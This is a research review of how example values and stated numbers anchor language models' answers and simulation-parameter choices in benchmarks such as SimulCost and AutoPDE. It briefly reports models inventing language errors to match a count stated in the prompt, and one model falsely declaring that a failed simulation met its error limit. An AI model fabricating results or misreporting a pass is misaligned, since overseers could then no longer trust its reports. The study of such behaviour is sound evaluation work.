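DeepSeek-R1 (25%) and Qwen3-235B (22%), the two models that reason at length before answering, had the lowest overall shares of anchored questions in Huang and colleagues' main test. GPT-4o, which answers directly, was close at 27.3%. Since the models also differ in size and training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations.

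Huang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by comparing several remedies for anchoring in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The most successful was a prompt that had the model state a standard for judging its answer, then use that standard when answering.

| Model and prompt | Semantic questions anchored | Numerical questions anchored | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original prompt | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
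| Llama, two-stage reasoning | 19.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen, original prompt | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen, two-stage reasoning | 34.5% | 50.0% | 40.8% |

Reasoning halved the anchoring rate on Llama's semantic questions and reduced it somewhat for Qwen, but it didn't reduce anchoring to unrelated numbers and may have increased it. Simply asking both models to think carefully left them slightly more anchored overall. Giving them relevant background knowledge didn't reliably help either, and on Llama's numerical questions, the share that counted as anchored rose from 29.0% to 62.2%.

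*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews some experiments on GPT models in which the anchoring effect survived both step-by-step reasoning and direct instructions to ignore the anchor. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a warning in the prompt to neutralise a stray number, and deleting the number is simpler and more dependable.

### Bias or sensible use of evidence?

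An agent that moves toward a number isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose it would choose 40 cells per side unaided, and an experienced engineer recommends 100. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best compromise is halfway between them, at 70. More generally, a sensible agent would choose

answer = (1 − w) · own estimate + w · number shown

where w is the weight that the number deserves. If the errors of the two estimates are independent and average out to zero, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

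w = σ²_own / (σ²_own + σ²_shown)

The σ² terms are the variances of the errors, so an agent should give more weight to the number when it is unsure of its own estimate or has good reason to trust the source.

An experimenter who showed this agent a high recommendation and a low one would measure an anchoring index of w. An index of 0.5 could therefore reflect good judgement or serious bias, depending on where the number came from. An outside observer rarely knows w. But when the number is uninformative, such as the output of a random-number generator, w is 0, so any consistent pull toward the number is bias.

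The agent also has to be able to tell that the number is uninformative. If an experimenter picks a mesh size at random but presents it as an expert's advice, the random assignment shows how much the advice affects the agent's choice, but not that the agent was wrong to use it.

Jhang applied this logic to several recent models by giving the same numbers different labels. The experiment used 50 factual questions, with anchors set at 1.5 times the true answer and at the true answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and another said it came from a reliable reference source. The index used logarithms:

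log anchoring index = ln(answer after high anchor / answer after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

This form compares ratios rather than differences, so it suits decisions whose plausible values span several orders of magnitude. Suppose an agent chooses a time step of 0.005 after seeing 0.001, and 0.02 after seeing 0.1. The ordinary index is 0.15, but the logarithmic one is 0.30, because the choice changed by a factor of 4 while the anchor changed by a factor of 100.

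When the prompt included random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had an average index of 0.039. Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without extended reasoning, had an index of about 0.946, so it nearly copied numbers that the prompt called random. The planned significance tests showed no clear effect of random numbers on Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, although Jhang warns that this doesn't prove there is none.

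Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. This lowered the anchoring index to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but raised it to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b.

The good results for the strongest models are little evidence of how they would respond to an anchor when unsure of the answer. Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash because a preliminary check showed that these models already knew too many of the answers, and a model that knows the answer should ignore even a reliable source that contradicts it.

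In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate. Accuracy on a set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how easily a stray number will sway a model, and the model's confidence in the particular decision is a better one.

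### What a stated number does to a benchmark

Whether a model's answer shifts because of bias or good sense matters for understanding the model, but much less for deciding whether a score is valid. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. Some prompts gave no error count. Others stated that the passage had "exactly" N errors, where N was the true count, two too many or two too few.

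One of Yang's scores, Count-F1, compares only the number of errors reported with the true number. For a single passage it works out as

Count-F1 = 2 · min(reported, true) / (reported + true)

If a model reports six errors in a passage that contains four, it scores 0.8 even if none of the six are real. The first column of the table below gives an anchoring index, which is the change in the mean reported count between the low and high prompts divided by the four-error difference between those prompts.

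| Model | Shift in reported count | Count-F1, no number | Count-F1, true count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 0.814 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 0.582 | 0.988 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0.858 | 0.999 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 0.758 | 0.993 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 0.702 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 0.582 | 0.599 |

Stating a count in the prompt moved GPT-5.4 from well behind Gemini 2.5 Flash to far ahead of it. A separate score for identifying the actual corrections was 0.201 without the count and 0.202 with it, so GPT-5.4 hadn't become better at finding errors. In a second test, on 83 passages, Yang had the models write out corrected text. Stating the true count raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average, but raised the quality of the corrections by only 0.04.

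Some models reached the number stated in the prompt by inventing errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one of them when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o repeated that correction and added five false ones, including four about spaces that weren't there.

This may not be bias. A prompt that says a text has exactly six errors gives the model a strong reason to report six, and Yang accepts that the models may just have been following instructions. The Gemini models' answers shifted little, but this isn't clear evidence of good judgement, because these models reported too few errors in every condition. Whatever the explanation, the count score no longer measured how well a model finds errors.

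The same reasoning applies to a recommended mesh size. If a specification recommends 64 cells per side and every agent uses 64, the benchmark can no longer compare how well they choose a mesh, even if they were all right to take the advice. If only some agents follow the advice, the scores partly measure deference, which helps or hurts an agent depending on whether the recommended value is good. This is a stronger argument for withholding recommended values than the claim that language models are biased, because it also applies to perfectly rational agents.

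It applies only to decisions that the benchmark is meant to test. If the aim is to test whether an agent can write the equations correctly, giving every agent the same mesh may make the comparison cleaner.

### From trivia to mesh sizes

In these experiments, models had to give facts, prices, judgements or counts, and none had to set up a simulation. The closest engineering evidence comes from SimulCost, where models had to choose simulation parameters after seeing worked examples.

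The effect may be stronger in engineering. A model can't recall the right mesh for a new problem, so it will often be unsure, which is when Owusu and Feldman found models most susceptible. The numbers in a specification also look relevant, unlike a number from a slot machine, because an agent could reasonably assume that whoever wrote a sample file chose a typical mesh size.

On the other hand, an agent can check a number by calculation, which wasn't possible with the pelican questions. It can work out the wavelength or apply an error bound, and if it is allowed to run its solver, it can test whether the error falls on a finer mesh.

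Even a real shift in an agent's choice may not change its score. In the earlier example with a baseline of 64 cells per side, anything from about 30 to 110 would pass. Suppose that Jhang's logarithmic indices carry over to mesh sizes, and that an agent that would have chosen 60 sees a placeholder of 128. Its choice would move to about 62 with the index for gpt-oss-120b, which still passes, and to about 123 with the index for Qwen3-8B, which makes the solver too slow to pass.

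## Do example values change the simulation settings a model chooses?

SimulCost offers the most direct evidence because it tests a model on the same simulation tasks with and without example settings in the prompt. With examples, the model did better when it had one attempt and worse when it had several. It's less clear that anchoring explains either result.

### The task and the scoring

Cao and colleagues built the benchmark from 12 simulators of fluids, heat, solids and plasmas. Their main results cover the 11 for which they could calculate how much computation a run takes by counting arithmetic operations. In most tasks the model chooses one parameter, such as the number of grid cells, the time step or a solver tolerance, and the prompt fixes the others at reasonable values. The goal is to meet one of three accuracy levels with as little computation as possible.

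In one SimulCost task, the model chooses the number of grid cells for simulating gas in a tube whose two halves start at different pressures. The prompt gives the equations and the numerical scheme, and explains that the number of cells determines their width, which is a role-only description. Unlike *PDEAgent-Bench*, SimulCost states the accuracy requirement, here a relative error of at most 0.01. The evaluator checks this by running the simulation at the chosen resolution and again with twice as many cells. The choice passes if the two results agree to within the limit and the solution is physically plausible.

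Besides the single-shot mode there is a multi-round mode, in which the model gets up to ten attempts. After each one it learns whether it passed, how large the error was and how much computation it has used so far. The second score measures thrift:

efficiency = reference cost / model's cost

The reference comes from a scan that involves no language model. For parameters where a finer setting always takes more computation and gives a more accurate result, the scan starts coarse and refines by a fixed ratio, such as by doubling the number of cells, until two successive runs agree. For other parameters, it tries every value on an evenly spaced grid and keeps the one that passes with the least computation. The single-shot reference is the computation used by the best setting found, so an efficiency of 1 means a near-optimal guess. The multi-round reference is the computation used by the whole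 scan, which is a much easier target.

In the gas problem, doubling the number of cells also doubles the number of time steps, so the amount of computation rises about fourfold. A model that picks 1,024 cells where 256 would do still passes, but its efficiency is about 0.06.

### Results without examples

| Model | Single-shot success | Single-shot success, high accuracy | Multi-round success | Single-shot efficiency | Multi-round efficiency |
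|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 49.9% | 80.8% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 41.0% | 66.1% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 33.8% | 77.1% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 34.6% | 67.7% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 34.4% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The models' success rates ranged from 45% to 62% on a single guess, and from 34% to 50% when the task required high accuracy. Feedback raised the rates to between 66% and 81%. But counting only successful runs, the models' trial and error used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that a model call a scanning algorithm instead of adjusting the numbers itself.

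Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model tested with examples, was second best on a single guess but worst over several rounds. It was also the only model that feedback didn't significantly help at the low accuracy level.

### What the examples changed

For that test, Cao and colleagues used five of the simulators and put records of earlier runs before the usual prompt. In one printed pair, from the gas problem, the first record is of a run with 4,096 cells and the parameter beta set to 1.0, which converged after 29,425,664 operations. The second is of a run with 200 cells and beta set to 1.5, which used 71,000 operations and did not converge. A note then warns that the new problem may have different settings, so the same values may give entirely different results.

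The examples came in three versions. "Matched" examples had the same accuracy level as the task and included costs. The second version left out the costs, and the third mixed examples from all three accuracy levels.

| Examples in the prompt | Single-shot success | Multi-round success | Single-shot efficiency | Multi-round efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 64.1% | 0.328 | 0.367 |
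| Matched, with costs | 63.8% | 53.2% | 0.445 | 0.377 |
| Matched, without costs | 73.4% | 53.1% | 0.364 | 0.470 |
| Mixed accuracy levels | 75.4% | 46.3% | 0.572 | 0.435 |

The paper reports a single-shot improvement of 17–29%, but these are percentage points; the relative improvement is 37–61%. The multi-round losses are 11 points for both matched versions and 18 for the mixed one. Efficiency didn't fall in either mode, so the multi-round runs that still passed were no more wasteful than before.

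When models had a single guess, examples helped most with solver tolerances and only modestly with grid resolution. Cao and colleagues suggest that examples help most with parameters that were rare in the models' training data.

The effect varied widely between simulators. The paper's breakdown covers four of the five. The overall averages match a calculation that weights every tuned parameter equally, so figures for the fifth, a plasma turbulence simulator, can be estimated.

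| Simulator | Single-shot: none / matched with costs / mixed | Multi-round: none / matched with costs / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in a tube | 38.1 / 50.3 / 66.4% | 50.8 / 39.8 / 39.8% |
| Heat in one dimension | 69.9 / 75.0 / 86.6% | 87.7 / 81.0 / 72.8% |
| Deforming solids | 34.3 / 49.7 / 71.3% | 35.2 / 36.4 / 28.7% |
| Flow around obstacles | 38.3 / 68.3 / 71.2% | 78.5 / 72.7 / 69.7% |
| Plasma turbulence (example figures derived) | 76.6 / about 92 / about 97% | 95.9 / about 58 / about 36% |

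The plasma simulator has 2 of the 13 parameters in the multi-round test but accounts for more than half of the overall loss. Matched examples did no harm on deforming solids. The size of the multi-round loss therefore depends heavily on one simulator, whereas the single-shot gain is broad.

### Did the examples anchor the model?

Cao and colleagues conclude that examples narrow the range of a model's first guess and then keep the model near the values it has seen, which hurts when it needs to explore. The first claim fits the data well, but the second has a problem, because a model with ten tries can always start with the guess it would have made with one.

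The heat simulator allows a direct comparison because its 295 tasks are the same in both modes. With mixed examples, the model passed 86.6% of them on a single guess and 72.8% with up to ten. If it had made the same first guess and stopped once it passed, the extra tries couldn't have lowered its success rate. On the plasma simulator, the rates were about 97% and 36%. Staying close to the examples can't fully explain the lower rate with more tries, because a single guess based on the same examples nearly always passed.

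Something about the multi-round procedure must have contributed. The model is prompted to start with a fairly coarse value and refine it later, so its first value probably differed from the one it would have chosen with only one guess. It may then have stopped too soon, or moved on from a value that worked, as happened in one logged run on the flow simulator. In that run, a model passed on its first attempt with a resolution of 20, but kept doubling it and finished with a failed simulation at 640. By then it had used about 15,000 times as much computation as the first attempt. The published success rates don't show which of these happened in the runs with examples, but a list of the values tried in each round would.

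The examples were informative, which explains the single-shot gain more simply than anchoring does. Beta, for instance, controls how strongly the scheme smooths sharp jumps. Without examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose 1.5 in 87% of the beta tasks on two of the simulators, while the scan's best value was 1.0 in 87% of them. The printed examples show a success at 1.0 and a failure at 1.5. They used different meshes, which could explain the different outcomes, but a model that switches to 1.0 is still following evidence and will usually be right. *PDEAgent-Bench* would treat an example like this as close to leakage.

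*Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), a paper on fitting simulations to data, describes this kind of behaviour as implicit Bayesian inference. SimulCost did not test uninformative numbers, so its results can't distinguish bias from this justified use of evidence.

The multi-round loss should be treated with caution for two more reasons. First, Cao and colleagues also tried 25 variants of their prompts, which raised success by about 7 percentage points on average in both modes. The 11-point loss isn't much larger than that, although the single-shot gains of 17 to 29 points are. Second, the result comes from one model from February 2025, and examples can affect models differently. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models on a classification task with zero to eight examples. GPT-4o-mini did best with eight, while Llama 3.3 70B did best with none,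 and its score fell from 0.91 to 0.64 with two.

### What a cleaner experiment would add

SimulCost rightly keeps the task prompt the same and only adds the examples before it. By contrast, *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a study of cancer patients' records, started from code whose prompts with and without examples also differed in wording. To separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the wording, the researchers had to write a second prompt without examples that differed only in two phrases.

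SimulCost does not include examples whose values carry no information. An experimenter could insert a line such as "n_space=64" or "n_space=1024", with a note that a random-number generator produced it, and compare the cell counts that the model then chose. Repeating the test with the same two numbers in a genuine run record would show how much more the model's choice shifts when it has a reason to. Jhang did something similar with factual questions, and cites AnchorBench, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues that also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Neither involves choosing simulation settings.

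Experimenters should settle the details of the design and analysis in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor, system prompts, questions and outlier rules. It produced 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment to demonstrate how such choices can lead to different conclusions.

### Related evidence from 2026

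Nobody seems to have repeated the SimulCost test with newer models, but several studies have looked at whether models get stuck near a value they have seen. The closest to SimulCost is *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026). Hyperparameters are the settings of a machine-learning method, and choosing them resembles choosing a mesh. Claude Haiku, a language model, received a default configuration and its score, then proposed improvements over 11 further trials, on eight datasets.

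The default alone reached 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation. The model's proposals raised that by 0.4 percentage points but brought no improvement on held-out data. On the vehicle dataset, the model finished at 73.3%, almost the same as the default's 73.5%, while random search reached 82.4%. Extending the model's search to 40 trials did not move it away from the default.

This looks like anchoring on the default, but Rodrigues and colleagues attribute it to the model's own prior, which favours "reasonable" configurations. Their design can't distinguish these explanations because they always gave the language model the default, though they withheld it from the conventional search methods in one of two comparisons. A run with no default, or with a deliberately odd one, would have distinguished them.

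Models can also get stuck without being given a value. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that language models, including GPT-5 models, settled too early on poor solutions in interactive tasks and made little use of a larger budget. Splitting the budget between independent attempts and periodically summarising the history both helped. In one SimulCost run without examples, a model choosing a grid spacing for a heat problem reached 0.025, which narrowly failed, and then tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248, which also failed. The scan's answer was 0.01. The model gave up after eight simulations and wrongly declared that an error of 0.000307 met a limit of 0.0003.

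An agent's own notes can have the same effect. *CaliMem* (2026) studies agents that search for ways to process data. It describes one that tried two alternatives to a setting of 2,000 genes, got lower scores, and recorded that 2,000 was already the best. Because the agent rereads its notes before each decision, a conclusion that is too broad can rule out better options for the rest of the run. *LEMCA* (2026) tested a log of past designs for control systems. In simple searches that always refined one design, the log supported steady progress but could also keep the search from moving past poor early choices. In a broader search that kept a population of designs, removing the log did no harm.

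Staying close to a known value can also be useful, and a good example helps someone who just wants a working simulation. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that the stronger models in evolutionary search made local refinements, and that more novel proposals were often a sign of failure. Engineers sometimes ask for this behaviour. The prompt in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) requires the agent to start from the closest tutorial case in OpenFOAM, a fluid-simulation package, and to modify only what is necessary. *TritonDFT* (Hu, Talit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for quantum-mechanical calculations of materials, which retrieves settings that worked for similar materials.

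Newer models may also be better at using feedback. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), seven language models each tuned a simulation of granular material three times, and 20 of the 21 sessions reached the target. The models needed only 62 adjustments in total and usually changed several parameters at once. The study used a single task with no example values, so it doesn't show how these models would respond to them.

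### What models choose when they see no value

Even when a prompt recommends no value, a model can still draw on numbers from its training. Cao and colleagues call one version of this "prior bias", where a model picks the same value regardless of the problem. Llama-3-70B chose a beta of 1.5 in all 134 of its beta tasks. It also chose 0.5 in 97% of cases for a parameter that blends two ways of estimating values between cells.

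The success rates suggest that fixed habits affect mesh and time-step choices too. On the one-dimensional heat problems, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell from 100% at the low accuracy level to 33% at the high one, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 98% to 36%. The drop should be much smaller for a model that adjusted its choices to the stated accuracy requirement.

The second pattern is a "conservative strategy", in which the model picks a setting far finer than it needs. In a run of EPOCH, a plasma code outside the main results, a model chose 1,000 particles per cell and explained that this balanced accuracy and compute. The reference value was 10, and the model's choice made the run use 200 times as much compute. On the plasma-turbulence simulator, the five models had single-shot efficiencies between 0.01 and 0.05, so their successful guesses typically used 20 to 100 times as much compute as the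 reference. Guesses this wasteful would probably fail a runtime threshold like that of *PDEAgent-Bench*, which is three times the baseline's runtime.

Over-fine guesses waste computation even when a conventional search takes over afterwards. Cao and colleagues found that following the model's guess with a conventional search raised success by 8.6 percentage points compared with letting the model make its own adjustments, but lowered efficiency by 0.52. In one case the model started at 0.10 when 0.50 was near-optimal, and computation was 13.8 times higher than necessary. *CAED-Agent*, which adds a lightweight predictive model to give feedback on computation use, also reports that language models have little sense of how much computation is needed when they tune simulations.

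More reasoning didn't fix these habits. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal, medium and high reasoning effort. Averaged over the accuracy levels, its single-shot success was 60.9%, 60.1% and 63.3% respectively, and its multi-round success at the same levels was 83.7%, 81.1% and 80.7%. In a pair of printed answers about the time step, GPT-5 gave similar justifications and values at minimal and high effort (0.4 and 0.3), and derived neither value from the problem. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models reason about stability but end up with a memorised default.

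*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) similarly found that extra deliberation did not reduce anchoring when the anchors were explicit. Asking the model to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five test questions, but the effect was modest, not statistically significant and reversed in one model.

An agent given no example value is therefore still influenced by its own default, which may be too coarse for a strict task and wasteful for an easy one. If the default is poor, as with beta, even an arbitrary number could happen to move the agent's choice in the right direction and improve the score. Researchers who compare only "number" with "no number" could then mistake anchoring for useful advice, so the experiment needs both a high and a low value.

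## Does naming a decision already help the agent?

A role-only description contains no numerical value, but it still shows the agent which choices matter. An experienced engineer often knows this without a reminder, so a specification that lists the decisions may supply part of the knowledge that the benchmark should test.

### When a reminder can help

Suppose that, with no reminder, an agent considers a particular decision with probability n. If it does, it chooses well with probability c. If it doesn't, its program falls back on a default, which is good enough with probability d. The agent then gets the decision right with probability n·c + (1 − n)·d. A reminder that always works raises n to 1, so

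gain from naming = (1 − n)·(c − d)

An agent might overlook stabilisation in 40% of the cases that need it, and choose well 80% of the time when it considers stabilisation. If leaving it out never works in those cases, naming it raises the success rate in them by 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percentage points. Naming mesh resolution gains close to nothing, because a program can't create a mesh without a number of cells, so the agent has to consider resolution anyway. Naming a decision can also do harm if the agent's deliberate choices are worse than the default.

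A description can also raise c by including what the choice depends on. For example, the Helmholtz line in PDEAgent-Bench relates the mesh to the wavelength.

### Do agents overlook numerical decisions?

Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested in *SCICONVBENCH* whether language models notice gaps in a request for a simulation or calculation. They removed information, such as a boundary condition or a solver setting, from 570 complete requests. The model could ask a simulated user one question per turn for up to 11 turns, and then had to write out the full task. Its instructions were to look for missing details in general.

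Numerics and solver choices were among the details the five models recovered least often. Only about 10% to 21% of the missing ones appeared correctly in the final text. This suggests that a specific reminder has a lot of room to help, but these rates probably overstate the problem. A request could have up to ten gaps, so a model might sensibly ask about the physics first. It might also choose a good solver that differs from the one in the original request.

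Somasekharan and colleagues also compared two prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One told the model to act as a requirements analyst and look for gaps and contradictions, and the other told it to ask whatever it would naturally ask. On requests with missing details, the analyst prompt helped in fluid mechanics, but the plain prompt did about as well or better in the other three fields, so a general instruction to be thorough isn't a good substitute for naming a decision. Neither prompt mentioned a mesh, a time step or a solver, so the comparison doesn't show what naming those decisions would do.

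*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman, 2026), a study of data preparation, comes closer. It gave agents raw data files with hidden hazards, such as unconverted units, gaps in coverage or a list of companies that omits those that failed. An agent can ignore any of these and still produce a normal-looking table. The benchmark has ten datasets, each with a plain brief and two or three variants, most of which name a particular hazard.

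Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 57% of the hazards that its prompt didn't name, and scored 76% on the corresponding measure for hazards that the prompt did name. Results varied far more between individual hazards. Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 together missed a mismatch between the data and its documentation in 36 of 37 runs, but missed a unit conversion in only 1 of 38, so a reminder about units would hardly have helped them.

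Chen and Arifuzzaman then added a planning step, in which Haiku wrote down its goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover, and a checking step after the work. Neither step contained task-specific advice, yet Haiku flagged 74% of the hazards the prompt did not name, nearly as many as it had flagged when the prompt named them. Its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure in data preparation is "substantially an elicitation problem rather than only a capability problem".

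Planning accounted for 0.103 of the 0.181-point gain in the score. Another 0.087 had nothing to do with hazards and came from accepting answers that Haiku had wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. Other effects nearly cancelled out. Chen and Arifuzzaman couldn't recalculate the flagging rates with the formatting corrected, so some of the gain in flagging may also come from accepting those answers. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, didn't benefit from the extra steps.

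Even with these reservations, the result is a warning for benchmark designers. If an agent knows about a risk but doesn't raise it unprompted, a list of decisions can improve its score without teaching it anything. This applies only to risks that the agent can overlook, though, and many numerical decisions are impossible to overlook.

### Models can get a named decision wrong

In *SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models had to choose between explicit and implicit solvers for ordinary differential equations, in which the unknown depends on a single variable, usually time. The prompt always named this decision.

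The choice between an explicit and an implicit method depends on whether the equation is stiff, meaning that part of its solution dies away much faster than the time span of interest. For y′ = −λy, the simplest explicit method multiplies y by 1 − λΔt at each step, so its result grows without bound if Δt is greater than 2/λ. With λ = 10,000 and a time span of 10, it needs at least 50,000 steps to avoid this, although the solution is practically zero by time 0.001. An implicit method is therefore the better choice.

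Gaonkar and colleagues wrote equations that look stiff but aren't. One might have the coefficient 5000·(sin(t + π/2) − cos t) − 2, which looks very large but always equals −2 because the two terms in brackets cancel. An explicit solver was the right choice for all of them.

Their base prompt was already a role-only description. It named the choice and explained that explicit solvers suit non-stiff equations and implicit solvers suit stiff ones. The guided prompt added an instruction to simplify the coefficients first and two numerical thresholds: eigenvalues far below −1000 typically mean a stiff equation, and eigenvalues above −100 a non-stiff one. (For a single equation like the one above, the eigenvalue is the coefficient of y.) The table shows how often some of the models chose correctly with each prompt.

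| Model | Algebraic | Inverse functions | Trigonometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5% → 31.5% | 3.6% → 14.6% | 6.5% → 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.7% → 83.3% | 54.5% → 60.0% | 26.1% → 78.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% → 92.6% | 74.5% → 90.9% | 54.4% → 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.6% → 100% | 76.4% → 100% | 21.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 77.8% → 79.6% | 89.1% → 98.2% | 54.4% → 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

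The base prompt gave GPT-4.1 two options and explained each, but the model chose the wrong one for 78% of the trigonometric equations. The printed reasoning shows that it treated a large coefficient as proof of stiffness. Although the prompt named the decision, the model still had to work out what kind of equation it was, which was the hard part. Qwen3-8B did that without help once it could reason before answering, so this test would probably be too easy for current models under either prompt.

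The gains from guidance are harder to interpret. A model that answered "explicit" without reading the equation would have scored 100%, so the guided prompt may have made some models more likely to call an equation non-stiff without making them better at distinguishing stiff equations from non-stiff ones. A fair test would include some stiff equations. Gaonkar and colleagues also added the thresholds and the simplification step together, so it is unclear which one helped. The thresholds are only rules of thumb, since an eigenvalue of −1000 causes no difficulty over a time span of 0.001.

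They also built a second collection of 1,000 stiff and non-stiff problems but didn't compare the two prompts on it. Its scores would have been weak evidence about the choice of solver anyway, because the scoring had no runtime limit. The SciPy routine in those tasks adjusts its own step size, so an explicit method can often solve a stiff equation accurately but slowly.

### Three levels of guidance, one set of results

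*MOOSEnger* describes a more promising design for simulations. Its ten manufactured-solution problems come with three kinds of prompt (explicit, module-aware and high-level), which differ only in how much introductory and software-specific guidance they contain. All three include the exact solution, source terms and boundary conditions, but the agent has to choose the mesh resolution and element order.

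The paper gives results only for the explicit prompts, so it can't show whether the extra guidance helped. With those prompts, the agent passed eight of the ten problems. The two failures were unrelated to the mesh. In one, the agent set up a constraint on the average value incorrectly, and in the other it put function names in fields that take numbers.

Even a poor mesh would probably have passed. The error limit was 0.1 for every problem, and for the steady diffusion problem with solution sin(πx)·sin(πy), a mesh of only 4 by 4 square cells with the simplest elements gives an error of about 0.03. The agent's error was 0.00016. Even a full comparison of the three prompts would therefore provide little evidence about choosing a mesh, unless the limit were much tighter.

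### Making the agent write its choices down

AutoPDE, the agent from Dong and colleagues, must fill in two cards before it writes any code. The diagnosis card describes the problem, including the type of equation, whether it is linear, whether flow or diffusion dominates, and how smooth the solution should be. The method card has a field for each main decision, with a menu of options. The options for stabilisation are "none", "supg", "upwind" and "other", and those for the linear solver are conjugate gradients, two other iterative methods and a direct solver.

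These menus recommend nothing, but they tell the agent more than a role-only description would. An agent that has never considered stabilisation learns that it exists and what two standard kinds are called. A similar menu for mesh resolution, such as "32, 64, 128 or other", would count as recommending values. The cards have no field for the number of cells, the size of the time step or the solver tolerance. AutoPDE sets those later, through trial runs.

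Dong and colleagues tested three reduced versions on 107 difficult cases, of which the full version passed 48.6% (52 cases). The pass rate fell to 14.0% (15 cases) without the method card and guides, 39.3% (42 cases) without the diagnosis card, and 37.4% (40 cases) without the trial runs.

| Version | Programs that ran | Programs that passed | Share of running programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
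| Full AutoPDE | 62 | 52 | 84% |
| No diagnosis card | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| No trial runs | 61 | 40 | 66% |
| No method card or guides | 23 | 15 | 65% |

Without the diagnosis card, ten fewer programs passed, but eleven fewer ran. The programs that ran were about as likely to pass as those that ran with the card. If writing a diagnosis had helped the agent choose better numerical settings, removing the card should have lowered that pass rate. The drop in passes may also be partly luck, since each case had only one run. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten cases about one time in six.

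Removing the trial runs produced the opposite pattern. The number of programs that ran barely changed, but twelve fewer passed. So for mesh sizes and tolerances, the help came from measuring the error and runtime.

The fall to 14.0% is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show whether naming the decisions or recommending answers helped the agent, because both the card, which names the decisions, and the guides, which recommend answers, were missing. The two are also linked, since the card's last field lists which guide to look up. Testing one version with the card but no guides, and another with the guides but no card, would separate their effects. If the card alone restored most of the lost passes, we could attribute the recovery to naming the decisions.

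The extra structure may not help on easy problems. With Claude Opus 4.6, mini-swe-agent, the simpler agent that AutoPDE extends, passed 49 of the 50 Poisson cases without cards or guides, while AutoPDE passed 42. The bare Claude model also beat AutoPDE on these cases. With GPT 5.1, AutoPDE passed 41 and mini-swe-agent passed 39. Most Poisson problems can be solved with a standard method, so an agent that deliberates over every setting has little to gain and might abandon a good default.

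### Stabilisation in convection problems

Stabilisation seems to be the decision where a reminder would help most, because a program can run without it and return a badly wrong answer. Dong and colleagues examined this in 41 convection–diffusion cases, in which a flow with velocity β carries a substance that also spreads with diffusivity ε. The Péclet number, |β|/ε, compares the two effects. When it is high, the plain finite element method tends to produce false oscillations. A common remedy, SUPG (streamline upwind Petrov–Galerkin), adds a term that acts like extra diffusion along the direction of flow.

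A search of the programs that five systems had written with Claude Opus 4.6 found a stabilisation term in nearly every program once the Péclet number exceeded 20, whether or not the system had cards. All five systems also tended to use finer meshes on the harder cases. The median rose from 80 to 128 cells per side for the bare model and from 64 to 100 for AutoPDE. The agents were already considering stabilisation and mesh size, perhaps helped by the benchmark's one-line notes on each family, so a further reminder would have added very little.

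Yet most of the programs failed. AutoPDE passed 44%, 43% and 30% of the cases with medium, high and extreme Péclet numbers, while mini-swe-agent, OpenHands and the bare model passed none. Dong and colleagues' explanation is that the values didn't fit together. The strength of the SUPG term, τ, should depend on the cell size h:

τ = (h / 2|β|) · (coth Pe_c − 1/Pe_c), where Pe_c = |β|h / 2ε

With a higher element degree p, h/p replaces h in the calculation. An agent that picks τ, h and p separately can choose values that each look reasonable but don't work together.

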